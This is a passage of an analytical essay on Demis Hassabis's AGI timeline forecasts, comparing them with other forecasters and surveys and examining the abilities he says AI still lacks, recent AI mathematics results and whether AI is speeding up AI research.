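This makes his forecast hard to score. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and a forecast of 50 per cent always scores 0.25. If Hassabis meant that AGI was 95 per cent likely within five years, he scores 0.0025 if it arrives by April 2031 and about 0.90 if it doesn't. If he meant 60 per cent, he scores 0.16 for a hit and 0.36 for a miss. The penalty for a miss is therefore two and a half times as large at 95 per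 cent as at 60, and the speech doesn't show which he meant.

His other statements help narrow down the probability. In January 2026 he stood by a 50 per cent chance of AGI by the end of the decade. In April he told Stebbings there was "a very good chance" of AGI within five years, which extends the period by only about four months, and said his view hadn't really changed. Spreading the 50 per cent evenly over the five years to the end of 2030 gives ten percentage points a year, so four more months add about three. On those assumptions, the Seoul forecast implied a probability of about 53 per cent.

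He may instead have become much more confident since January, in which case "not really" was the wrong answer to Stebbings's question. The dates he gave in May make this explanation more likely, but it is a guess about what he was thinking.

A range of years without a probability is even harder to score. "Two to three years" could mean that he is nearly certain AGI will come in that window, or only that the window contains his best guess. If AGI arrived in 2030, the Seoul forecast would be right and the October one wrong. The ranges he gave from January 2025 to October 2026 cover every year from 2028 to 2035, so if AGI arrived in any of those years, an admirer could pick an interview afterwards that showed he had been correct. The fair test is to choose one statement in advance, and the deadline of April 2031 is clear enough to use.

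### What other forecasters are dating

Other people's dates often refer to different events from his. Shane Legg's forecast comes closest. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, Legg distinguishes minimal AGI from full AGI. He defines minimal AGI as an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, while full AGI covers the whole range of human thinking, including the kind that produces new scientific theories and symphonies. He gives minimal AGI a 50 per cent chance by 2028 and expects full AGI three to six years after it.

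Hassabis uses "AGI" to mean what Legg calls full AGI. Legg, whose blog posts Hassabis cites as evidence that he is on track, would expect full AGI between 2031 and 2034 if minimal AGI came in 2028. That is later than the Seoul forecast for nearly the same event. Comparing Legg's 2028 with Hassabis's 2030 would wrongly suggest that Legg expects it sooner.

Amodei made his forecast because he expects models that are good at coding and AI research to help build the next generation of models, which will do the same job faster. In the Davos debate he said that some of Anthropic's engineers no longer wrote any code, and that models might be doing most or all of a software engineer's work within six to twelve months. He was unsure how much AI could speed up the rest of the work, since making chips and training models take time, but he found it very hard to see how the whole process could take longer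 than a few years. Hassabis was less sure that models could keep building better models without people, especially in sciences where someone has to run an experiment to check an answer. Amodei thought this difference explained their disagreement over dates.

Amodei's date has been steadier than Hassabis's. In January 2025, Kanchwala reports, he expected AI to outdo nearly everyone at nearly everything in two or three years. In January 2026 he said that AI better than humans at everything was maybe one to two years away, or a little longer. Both statements point to 2027. Anthropic also made an official forecast in March 2025, in recommendations to the White House science office. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes the company as expecting "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with intellectual abilities matching those of Nobel Prize winners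 in most disciplines. Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, was sceptical of the date. The forecast is nearly due, so Anthropic will have to defend it or abandon it well before Hassabis's can be checked.

The AI Futures Project, a small research group that published the scenario *AI 2027*, uses an explicit model to forecast when AI will reach a milestone it calls the Automated Coder. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines this as AI so good that a leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model tracks effective compute, which is roughly computing power adjusted for better algorithms, and estimates how much of it an Automated Coder would need.

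The group first made that estimate from measurements by METR, an organisation that tests what AI agents can do. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can manage, by how long a human expert needs for the same task. But nobody knows what time horizon would be enough to replace engineers, or whether any finite one would be. The group now prefers to start from uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up engineers at the leading companies. If AI makes an engineer 1.5 times as fast, the gain is 0.5. Three doublings raise that gain to 4, which makes the engineer five times as fast. The group estimates how long each doubling takes and extends the trend to the speed-up it expects from an Automated Coder.

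This is more open to inspection than anything Hassabis has offered, because a critic can change an assumption and see how the date changes. The dates still haven't been stable. In AI Futures Project's April update, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 after only three months. In August the dates hardly changed.

Then in November Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, reported that all of them now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. By this they mean AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given it only even odds of arriving before 2029. They changed their minds because of a very uncertain estimate from METR of how much faster Anthropic was now making progress.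 METR put the rate at about twice the historical one but would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. The group published in a hurry and warned that their modelling might contain errors, but they thought these were very unlikely to overturn the conclusion.

They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. This is the figure to compare with Hassabis's, because that achievement is about as demanding as his definition of AGI. They put roughly even odds on it happening at least ten months before his window opens in October. Their forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development much. Hassabis attached no such condition in Seoul, so a pause agreed between governments could make his forecast wrong but would not count against theirs.

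Forecasters disagree about the timing. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raises its estimate of the probability that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, but only from about 15 per cent to a little under 30, and calls these guesses unstable. The forecasting group Sentinel is closer to the AI Futures Project. Nextgov/FCW reported in November that it had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

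Surveys of AI researchers have produced much later dates. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Their combined answers gave a 50 per cent chance by 2047 that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, 13 years earlier than in a survey from the year before. The equivalent date for automating every *occupation* was 2116. Machines that can do every task can do every job, so the 69-year difference must come mostly from the wording, and an expert's date may have little thought behind it. The survey is also three years old, and its respondents had not seen the agents that changed other forecasters' minds.

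| Who | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis, October 2026 | All human cognitive capabilities | October 2028 to October 2029 |
| Legg | Full AGI, including new scientific theories | 2031 to 2034, if minimal AGI comes in 2028 |
| Amodei, January 2026 | Better than humans at everything | 2027, or a little later |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI a company prefers to the best human AI researchers | likely in 2027 |
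| Same | Beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35 to 65 per cent before 2028 |
| Redwood Research | Full automation of AI research | just under 30 per cent by the end of 2028 |
| Sentinel, November 2026 | Superhuman AI | about 2028 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 survey | Every task, better and more cheaply | 50 per cent by 2047 |

By the end of 2026, people who follow AI closely no longer considered "within five years" a bold forecast, and several thought it too cautious. It was still bold compared with the last big survey, and slightly bold compared with Legg's forecast.

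### Who gains from an early date

The head of an AI company has reasons to say that AGI is close, since an early date attracts investors, recruits and the attention of presidents. Hassabis has raised similar concerns about others in the field. He told Perrigo that there had been "a lot of watering down" of the definition of AGI, and that raising money was one of the reasons. At Stanford he said that some of his peers were "way too certain" and that there might be ulterior motives behind some of their messaging, including money. Any discount that listeners apply to his rivals' claims for this reason should apply to his as well.

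He has also admitted to choosing words for effect. At Google's developer conference in May, he said that humanity was standing in the "foothills of the singularity", meaning the start of an era that AGI would transform. He told Axios that some of his terms were "a little bit provocative", and that he wanted governments, economists and the public to prepare more urgently. He didn't say that he had adjusted his date for the same reason. But someone who wants governments to hurry has a reason to name an early year, even if he never thinks about money, and in Seoul he was talking to a president and a science minister.

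His defenders can point out that he has usually given later dates than his rivals. In 2025 a profile in TIME called his forecast of five to ten years "a rather pessimistic view when judged by industry standards". Sam Altman of OpenAI was predicting AGI within Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029, and Amodei thought it could come as early as 2026. If Hassabis only wanted attention, he would have given dates as early as theirs. This is a decent reply, but being more cautious than Altman and Amodei is a low bar, since both run companies that depend on outside investors more than Google does.

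Self-interest does not easily explain Hassabis's late dates. A laboratory that is behind has reason to say there is plenty of time, and Minton Beddoes recalled a sense in early 2025 that Google DeepMind was lagging behind OpenAI. But by January 2026 she thought the order had changed, and he was still saying five to ten years. If both early and late dates count as evidence of self-interest, the theory can explain any date he gives and cannot help us decide which dates to believe.

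He gave his shortest timeline in October, after he had stopped running the laboratory day to day. That adds only a little to the forecast's credibility, because he was still the laboratory's chair.

Hassabis and Amodei also say they would prefer AGI to come later. At Davos, Hassabis said it might be good to have a slightly slower pace than even his own timelines implied, so that society could get the change right. Amodei replied, "I prefer your timelines." When Minton Beddoes suggested that Amodei could slow down, he said that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace. It is easy for both men to wish for more time while they carry on, but the exchange counts against the idea that they forecast early dates because they want AGI to come early.

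The better defence is that people who don't sell AI models have moved the same way at about the same time. Between January and April 2026, Hassabis went from five to ten years to within five. Over roughly the same months, Kokotajlo moved his date for the Automated Coder about a year and a half earlier, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his by a similar amount. A forecaster who now works at METR writes in Planned Obsolescence (2026) that predictions about software engineering she had made on 14 January already felt "much too conservative" within weeks. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she writes that she had also predicted AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. She thought AI had plainly proved her wrong by the summer, but when she checked, she found the case more ambiguous. When people with different interests change their minds at the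 same time, the most likely cause is something they all saw, and in early 2026 that was agents doing long pieces of software work.

*Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises his estimate of three to five years on two grounds. It argues that the estimate is hard to reconcile with his own list of abilities that AI still lacks, and it notes that confident predictions of this kind have failed since the 1950s, when the field's founders hoped to achieve something similar in a single summer. Its examples include Amodei's prediction in March 2025 that AI would take over 90 per cent of coding by September, which had not come true by then, even at Anthropic.

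That history is a good reason to start out doubtful, but smaller predictions whose dates have already passed help distinguish one forecast from another. Amodei's prediction was wrong about the month, but by January 2026 some of his engineers had stopped writing code. Hassabis told Perrigo in April 2025 that coding assistants would be "very good" by the following year, and they were. He also said then that an automated researcher able to contribute meaningfully to AI research was "a few years away", which the forecasters who have since changed their minds think was too slow. On this small record, the people building AI have sometimes predicted advances months too early, and Hassabis has been cautious at least as often as hasty.

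The agreement among independent forecasters is also weaker evidence than their number suggests. The AI Futures Project built its first model on METR's time horizons and changed its mind in November because of METR's estimate. Redwood Research also states its expectations in time horizons, and a METR employee writes Planned Obsolescence. Their methods differ, but they draw on many of the same measurements, mostly of software work. If success at software is a poor guide to the rest of what a human mind can do, they will all be wrong for the same reason.

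## The abilities he says are still missing

Hassabis thinks AGI will take more than success at software. In most of his long interviews, he lists abilities that people have and AI systems lack, and he says an AGI would need all of them. The list makes his forecast of AGI by April 2031 easier to test, because AI systems would need to have every one of these abilities by then.

### Bigger models, and perhaps one or two breakthroughs

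He gave a full version of his technical case to Harry Stebbings in 20VC's *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis on Why AGI is Bigger than the Industrial Revolution* (2026), an interview broadcast on 7 April, 20 days before the Seoul speech. He is sure that large foundation models, the general-purpose kind behind Gemini and ChatGPT, will be a key part of any AGI, but unsure whether they will be the whole of it.

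A foundation model first learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word. Training adjusts its parameters, the billions of internal numbers that determine its output, to improve those predictions. Developers have found that the error falls in a regular way as they add parameters, data and computing power, and they call these patterns scaling laws. Each further cut in the error multiplies the computing power a developer needs, so progress gets more expensive. Hassabis told Stebbings that early generations had almost doubled in performance each time and that this had to slow at some point. But in Versolexis' transcript he still calls the returns "very substantial".

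He named computing power as the main bottleneck. Bigger models need more of it, and researchers also need it for experiments. An algorithm that works in a small trial may fail in a full-sized model, so they have to test it at a reasonable scale first. A shortage of chips therefore also slows the search for new ideas, so he can consistently believe that computing power is the main constraint and that an idea may be missing.

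His estimate of the odds that AGI still needs a new idea changed slightly during 2026. In January he said that, if pushed, he would bet on needing one or two more big innovations (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*). In April he told Stebbings the chance was 50/50. He gave the same odds to the start-up investor Y Combinator, in an interview recorded shortly before he left for Korea, and added that he didn't think more than one or two ideas were missing. He also put AGI at "2030 or something like this" in that interview. Those are his own words in English, and they make the president's office's version of the Seoul forecast more believable. His date for AGI moved earlier over the same months.

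In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), Hassabis says he wouldn't be surprised if AGI needed a few more breakthroughs on the level of transformers or deep reinforcement learning. The transformer is the network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that nearly all language models use. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network learns by trial and error which actions lead to a reward.

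This view suits Google DeepMind. Hassabis says that Google and DeepMind made about 90 per cent of the breakthroughs behind modern AI, and that laboratories able to invent new algorithms will pull ahead as existing ideas yield less. If scaling alone were enough, the advantage would go to whoever bought the most chips. He may still be right, but the head of a large research laboratory is likely to think that research matters.

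His list of missing abilities has changed less than his dates for AGI. In January 2025 he told Kantrowitz that models lacked reasoning, hierarchical planning, long-term memory, consistency and the ability to invent hypotheses. By 2026 the last four were still on the list, but he spoke of "long-term reasoning" instead of reasoning in general, so he evidently thought part of that gap had closed.

### Continual learning and memory

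When developers finish training a model, they freeze its parameters. After that, the model can use new information only if it fits into the context window, the amount of text and other data the model can take into account at once. A product can save notes and insert them into the next conversation, so an assistant can seem to remember its user even though the model itself hasn't learned anything.

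Developers can't simply keep training a network on new material. The same parameters contribute to many abilities, so the new training can damage old skills. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

Hassabis thinks that context windows are a crude substitute for learning. People can hold only about seven digits in working memory, while a model can take in a million tokens or more. But people keep what matters, while a context window also fills up with trivial or wrong information. He told Y Combinator that a million tokens hold only about 20 minutes of live video. At that rate, an assistant that watched its user's life for 16 hours a day would fill 48 windows daily. Even if the assistant could store everything, it would still have to find the relevant moment, and he says that this search takes resources too.

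The method he has in mind is based on the brain, which replays important episodes from the day during sleep and works them into what it already knows. Hassabis studied the hippocampus, the part of the brain involved, for his doctorate. DeepMind's 2013 Atari program borrowed the idea by storing past play and training on it again, and a later version of AlphaGo kept building on what it had already learned. He would like to combine these techniques with foundation models. Learning this way is much easier in games, though, because every game ends in a score. A model that kept learning from its users would also be trained on false statements, with no score to identify them.

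He told Kantrowitz in January that a technique for changing the model itself over time "has not been cracked yet". Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is more hopeful about this problem. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, a training method that keeps resetting a few of a network's least useful units so that the network always has fresh capacity for learning. Sutton and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. Their target, not yet reached, is a trillion-parameter system that runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses.

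Recent evidence is thinner for this gap than for any other on his list. The best published figure is still GPT-5's 2025 score of zero out of ten for long-term memory storage. A newer system with well-organised notes might do much better on such a test, since recalling a colleague's name only takes a good lookup. Notes help less with skill, because someone who has been in a job for six months works faster and makes fewer mistakes, often without being able to write down what has changed.

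### Long-term planning

Reasoning models plan by writing out intermediate steps before they answer, and agents choose an action, observe the result and choose again. This step-by-step approach works well for tasks of a few hours. Hassabis contrasts it with a student who spends four years on a degree to have a better job in ten years. The student's plan is hierarchical because the distant goal stays fixed while the student divides the way there into stages and works out the details of each stage only on reaching it. An agent that works step by step can drift from the goal, or build on an early mistake for so long that the rest of the work is useless.

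He expects part of the solution to come from AlphaGo, which searched through possible continuations before each move. It could do that because the rules of Go determine the position that follows each move. A career or a company has no such rules, so a planner would need a learned model of how the world responds to actions.

The most informative test of longer work is the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025 in a paper of that name. AI agents attempt real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and the score is the share of projects in which the agent's result is at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5 per cent. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and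 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

A sixteenfold rise in 13 months is the best evidence that Hassabis was right to shorten his timeline. But freelance projects leave much of planning untested, because the client has already turned a larger aim into a defined job, which usually takes hours or days.

A second test, FrontierCode 2.0, measures whether the maintainer of a software project, the person responsible for its code, would accept a change written by AI. The coding company Cognition launched it in October 2026. A maintainer can reject a change that works perfectly today because it will make the code harder to extend later, so the test rewards a little foresight. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 per cent, the best result in Anthropic's comparison.

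Nobody will be able to directly test the long-term planning Hassabis describes before his five-year forecast ends, because a ten-year plan takes ten years to succeed or fail. Anyone judging the forecast in 2031 would have to infer that ability from shorter projects or simulations.

### Original scientific ideas

A language model learns to continue text as people would, so on its own it tends to produce text that resembles what people have already written. Reinforcement learning can push it further by rewarding correct answers. DeepMind's AlphaEvolve goes further still by having a language model propose solutions and an evolutionary program keep the best ones and generate variations on them. Both methods need someone to set the problem and a way to score the answers, and neither has an obvious way to score how good a question is.

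That is why Hassabis separates solving a problem from thinking of one worth solving. In January he told Kantrowitz that solving Erdős problems, the hundreds of open questions left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, was still far from true invention, no matter how many AI solved. He told Manyika that AI lacked true creativity, such as the ability to come up with a conjecture as meaningful as the Riemann hypothesis. Within the year, AI had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

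The results had been building up for months. By July, Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* already described AI's autonomous contributions to research mathematics as significant. In August OpenAI published solutions to ten problems, at a cost of less than $2,000 each. Mathematicians had made no progress on the main result of any of these problems for at least a decade. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without finding a solution.

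OpenAI's release of 6 October was much larger. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the company gave a model about 4,000 major open problems and published results on 372 of them, or 9 per cent. The model fully solved 63 per cent of those 372 and settled special cases of another 27 per cent. It therefore fully solved about 6 per cent of the original 4,000, an extraordinary share for questions that had defeated specialists. Each result took the equivalent of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, at a very rough cost of $100 to $1,000. OpenAI soon withdrew three proofs, and another 14 needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level.

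Some mathematicians saw originality in the proofs. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes a trick he had brought from one branch of mathematics into another, replacing a geometric space with a more abstract object. He found the trick in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he says "could not be farther apart", and called both solutions deeply creative. Hassabis's distinction leaves out this kind of creativity. The trick was Sauer's and other people had posed the problems, but nobody had seen that the trick would solve them.

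The Riemann hypothesis is a harder case for Hassabis. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859 as a statement about where a certain function equals zero. It matters because it would limit the error in a formula that estimates how many prime numbers there are below any number x. Primes are the whole numbers above 1 that are divisible only by 1 and themselves, and they become rarer as numbers grow. If the hypothesis is true, the formula's error never grows much faster than the square root of x. For example, there are about 38 billion primes below a trillion, and the estimate would be off by at most about 1.1 million.

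On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's Claude models. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after four checks. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code and got the same proof file. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem he proved exactly matched the statement in Mathlib, and several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

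These checks work without anyone understanding the proof, and nobody fully understands it yet. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that there is no human-readable paper and that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. This makes it hard to say how original the proof is, or whose ideas it contains. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) relays Alpöge's account. He says he started with an easier version of the problem, then moved Claude on to a setting in which he hoped to combine two ideas, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The work took months of expert guidance, whereas OpenAI's model had produced most of its October results from a single prompt.

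In April, Hassabis told Y Combinator that existing systems might be able to invent a game like Go if a brilliant enough person used them and supplied the creative impetus. Alpöge seems to have been that person for the Riemann hypothesis. The result isn't AGI by Hassabis's definition, which requires the system to supply the impetus itself, but it suggests that less is missing than his remark about Erdős problems implied.

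djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, measured how unusual the year was. The analysis ranks open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them, and finds that 32 of the top 100 were resolved in the six months to early December. That is more than in the years from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a single year was four. An obvious suspicion is that AI mostly finds counterexamples, which a computer might stumble on by trying a great many cases. But counterexamples made up only a fifth of AI's results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. The share in OpenAI's October release was almost the same, 78 out of 372.

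None of these counts measure whether AI asks good questions, because they all start from problems that people had already posed. But posing and solving problems are less separate than Hassabis makes them out to be. A mathematician trying to prove something deep first has to guess which smaller statements are true and would help, and then prove those. A system that solves famous problems from a single prompt must be making many such guesses well. It hasn't yet proposed a conjecture that mathematicians then devote their careers to.

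The results also don't show that AI can do the same for science in general. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) said he knew of no direct practical uses for them. One result speeds up the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal down into its frequencies, but the theoretical saving on a list of a trillion numbers is less than one part in a trillion. Aaronson thinks people who dwell on this misunderstand how mathematics eventually advances science and technology, and he is probably right. Still, Einstein's theory had to match the observed orbit of Mercury as well as be consistent, and a proof checker can't test whether a theory matches observations.

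### Understanding the physical world

Language models learn about the world mostly from descriptions of it, and Hassabis admits that this worked better than he expected. At Stanford, according to McDowell, he called transformers' success with language probably the only scientific surprise of the past 15 years. He thinks it worked because language is more grounded in reality than linguists thought, and because the people who rate a model's answers during training add some more grounding, since they know what the world is like.

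He wants to close the rest of the gap with world models, systems that predict what will happen next in a physical scene. Google's video generator Veo can produce ten or twenty seconds of realistic film, so it must have learned something about how liquids flow and objects fall. Genie, a related system, generates scenes that a user can move around in. A robot with a good world model could simulate several ways of doing a task and choose the best before it moved. Hassabis concedes that the videos look realistic but aren't completely accurate physically, which is a serious limitation if a robot uses such a model to plan. A robot that closed its hand a tenth of a second too late would drop the glass it was trying to catch, even if a film of a person catching it with the same timing looked right.

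In November 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested whether general-purpose language models could control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* reports that the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 test episodes. Astra is not a specialised robotics system, so the result supports Hassabis's view that foundation models pick up a fair amount about the physical world. But it is far from his standard for AGI, even in a simulator without worn joints or wet floors. He told Kantrowitz that an AGI should have physical intelligence as well, and pointed to the way elite athletes control their bodies.

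### Consistency

Hassabis told Stebbings that inconsistency, the jaggedness he had also complained about in Bangalore, was maybe one of the biggest problems left.

One cause is the way developers train models. In mathematics and programming, a computer can check answers automatically, so developers can run millions of practice problems and reward the model for each correct answer. They can't do this nearly as well for a floor plan or a piece of advice. Models therefore improve fastest at tasks a computer can easily check, largely regardless of how easy people find them. Training on more kinds of task should help, as should building systems that test their own work before presenting it.

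One of his examples is already out of date. He complained to Manyika that language models couldn't learn a new game, but OpenAI's GPT-6 family has since scored 99.95 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to discover.

AI models also still fall short in ordinary professional work. Eleven days before Alpöge released his proof, Anthropic reported that its best public model had failed to match the human professional on 59 per cent of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Alpöge used internal models and months of his own expertise, but no human mathematician of that calibre would have such a record in ordinary office work. The projects come from many trades, and no single freelancer could match the specialists on 41 per cent of them. Hassabis can't excuse the model on those grounds, however,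 because he measures AGI against everything a human brain can do, not against one person.

These scores are also an imperfect measure of consistency, since a model can fail a project just because the project is hard. A better test would be to ask a model the same question in many wordings and count how often rewording made the answer worse.

### LeCun, Marcus and the limits of language models

Some critics think Hassabis is building on the wrong foundation. The best known is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on neural networks. LeCun regards language models as a dead end for reaching human-level intelligence. He argues that text captures little of the world, and that young children learn how objects behave by watching and touching them, long before they learn to read. He wants to build systems that predict the important features of what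 will happen next, rather than every word or pixel, and use those predictions to plan.

Hassabis agrees with a good part of this. He thinks AGI may need world models, but he expects engineers to build them on top of foundation models, and he told Y Combinator that he couldn't imagine anyone concluding in a couple of years that the present approach was a dead end. Sutton, who estimates that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence, is somewhere between them. The humanoid test result slightly supports Hassabis's view, because even the best language model shouldn't have managed 61 episodes if these models had learned nothing useful about bodies and space.

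In lectures from 2023 onwards, LeCun also made a mathematical argument. Suppose each token a model writes has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, these errors are independent, and nothing corrects them. The probability that an answer of *n* tokens is right is then (1 − *e*)^*n*, which shrinks towards zero as the answer gets longer. If *e* is one in a million, a text of 17 million tokens has about a four in a hundred million chance of being right.

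All 17 million lines of Alpöge's proof passed verification. LeCun's arithmetic is correct, but his assumption that nothing corrects the errors is wrong wherever a tool like Lean can reject a faulty step and let the model try again. The results of 2026 show that his objection no longer holds for mathematics and much of programming. It still partly applies to work where mistakes stay hidden for months, such as managing people or planning a clinical trial.

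Gary Marcus, the psychologist who dismissed the "AGI has arrived" post in September, has argued for decades that neural networks are reliable only on problems close to their training examples. In 2022 he wrote that deep learning was hitting a wall. That description no longer holds, because AI has resolved about a third of the most discussed open problems in mathematics in the past year. His criticism that AI is unreliable has held up better, since AI failed at 59 per cent of the freelance projects.

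Marcus can also claim some credit. He has long recommended combining neural networks with symbolic systems, which follow explicit rules, and a language model that writes proofs for Lean to check is such a combination. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that he was very interested in such hybrids and counted AlphaGo and AlphaFold among them. He and Marcus are closer on the remedy than their public positions suggest.

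### Can the gaps close in time?

The most direct objection to the Seoul forecast is that Hassabis's date is hard to reconcile with his own list of missing abilities. Bouchard (2025) raised this objection, which doesn't depend on any view about language models, in the Effective Altruism Forum post *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI*. Bouchard adds that Hassabis seems unsure whether the list is complete, and that most of the problems on it are decades old. Researchers were publishing on hierarchical reinforcement learning, for example, in the early 1990s. Bouchard suggests forecasting each missing ability separately and suspects that most people who tried this would arrive at later dates.

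The arithmetic supports that suspicion. If each of the five gaps has an independent 80 per cent chance of closing by April 2031, the chance that all five close is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 per cent. On the same assumption of independence, a 75 per cent chance of AGI would require each gap to have about a 94 per cent chance of closing.

Hassabis could answer that the gaps aren't independent. A system that learned from experience would probably also plan better and make fewer careless mistakes, so one breakthrough might close several gaps. If they all closed or stayed open together, the chance would be the full 80 per cent. The true chance presumably lies somewhere in the wide range between the two figures. Progress since Bouchard wrote in December 2025 also favours Hassabis, because scores on long tasks and hard problems rose much faster than one would expect from a list of decades-old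 obstacles.

Hassabis gives a 50 per cent chance that a big idea is missing. Suppose AGI is 95 per cent likely by April 2031 if nothing is missing. For the overall chance to be 75 per cent, AGI would then have to be 55 per cent likely even if something is missing. So if an idea is missing, he needs better-than-even odds that someone finds one as important as the transformer, builds it into a full-sized system and gets that system to AGI within five years.

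The historical evidence for his forecast is mixed. Google's researchers published the transformer in 2017, and ChatGPT appeared more than five years later. If the missing idea took that long to develop, it would have had to exist already when he spoke in Seoul for his forecast to hold. Reasoning models advanced much faster. OpenAI released its first one in September 2024, and by the following summer such systems were winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Reasoning models are probably the better guide, because laboratories now have far more computing power and staff than in 2017. However, they were an extension of existing models, and continual learning may need a deeper change.

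Hassabis hasn't explained in detail which of the gaps looked smaller to him when he shortened his forecast in October. 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026) notes that Google DeepMind still has several technical limits to overcome. 澎湃新闻 gives progress at Isomorphic Labs, the drug-design company he also runs, as one reason for the shorter timeline. In February Isomorphic reported that its system was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 at predicting how a protein and another molecule fit together in the hardest cases. That could matter a great deal for medicine, but a system built for one kind of problem is poor evidence that a general one will soon remember, plan and ask its own questions. Hassabis also said that the remaining work was hard but that he saw nothing impossible in it. Bouchard could accept that and still doubt the date, because a solvable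 problem can take ten years to solve.

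## Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Hassabis's five-year forecast and Bouchard's doubts about it both depend partly on assumptions about how quickly AI researchers make progress. That pace may be changing, because researchers now hand part of their work to AI.

### How the loop works

AI laboratories improve their models largely by trial and error. A researcher thinks of a change, such as a new way to reward a model during training, writes the code, runs it on a cluster of chips and compares the result with the old version. Most changes don't help. Agents now write much of the code, and can also start the runs, restart those that crash and summarise the results. The researcher gets through more experiments in a week and finds more changes that work. These go into the next model, which makes a better agent and can take over more of the work on its successor.

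This loop is called recursive self-improvement. Revenue adds to it, because better models earn more money, which companies spend on chips. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd puts frontier companies' revenue growth, excluding Google's Gemini, at 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualised eightfold in early 2026.

In May 2026 Hassabis told Axios that the industry was seeing "soft self-improvement", meaning that coding agents were making engineers much more productive. People still choose the experiments and judge the results, so research can't move faster than they can think. In a stronger form of self-improvement, AI would do this work itself and start on the next model without waiting for anyone. Axios reported that systems were not yet getting better on their own, though Hassabis said that all the leading laboratories were "quite focused" on self-improvement.

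Experts disagree about whether the soft form leads to the strong one. *When AI Builds AI*, by Newman, Khan and colleagues, reports on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Some observers think the growing use of AI in research is a sign that full automation is coming, perhaps with a rapid jump in capabilities. Others see it as a mundane extension of the software tools that programmers have always used.

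### What a faster pace does to a five-year date

Suppose that on the day of the Seoul speech, AGI was five years of work away at the pace of April 2026. If the pace doubles after one year, the remaining four years of work take two years. AGI then arrives after 1 + 4/2 = 3 years, in April 2029.

If the pace doubles every year, the first two years cover three of the five years of work. The remaining two take six months at four times the original pace. The total is 1 + 1 + 2/4 = 2.5 years, so AGI arrives in late October 2028.

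Endless doubling therefore saves only six months compared with a single doubling, because most of the work is finished before the later doublings can help. The timing of the first doubling matters more. If it comes after three years instead of one, the work takes 3 + 2/2 = 4 years. So a modest speed-up in 2026 or 2027 could bring the date in the Seoul forecast forward by a year or more, while a runaway loop in 2030 would change it little.

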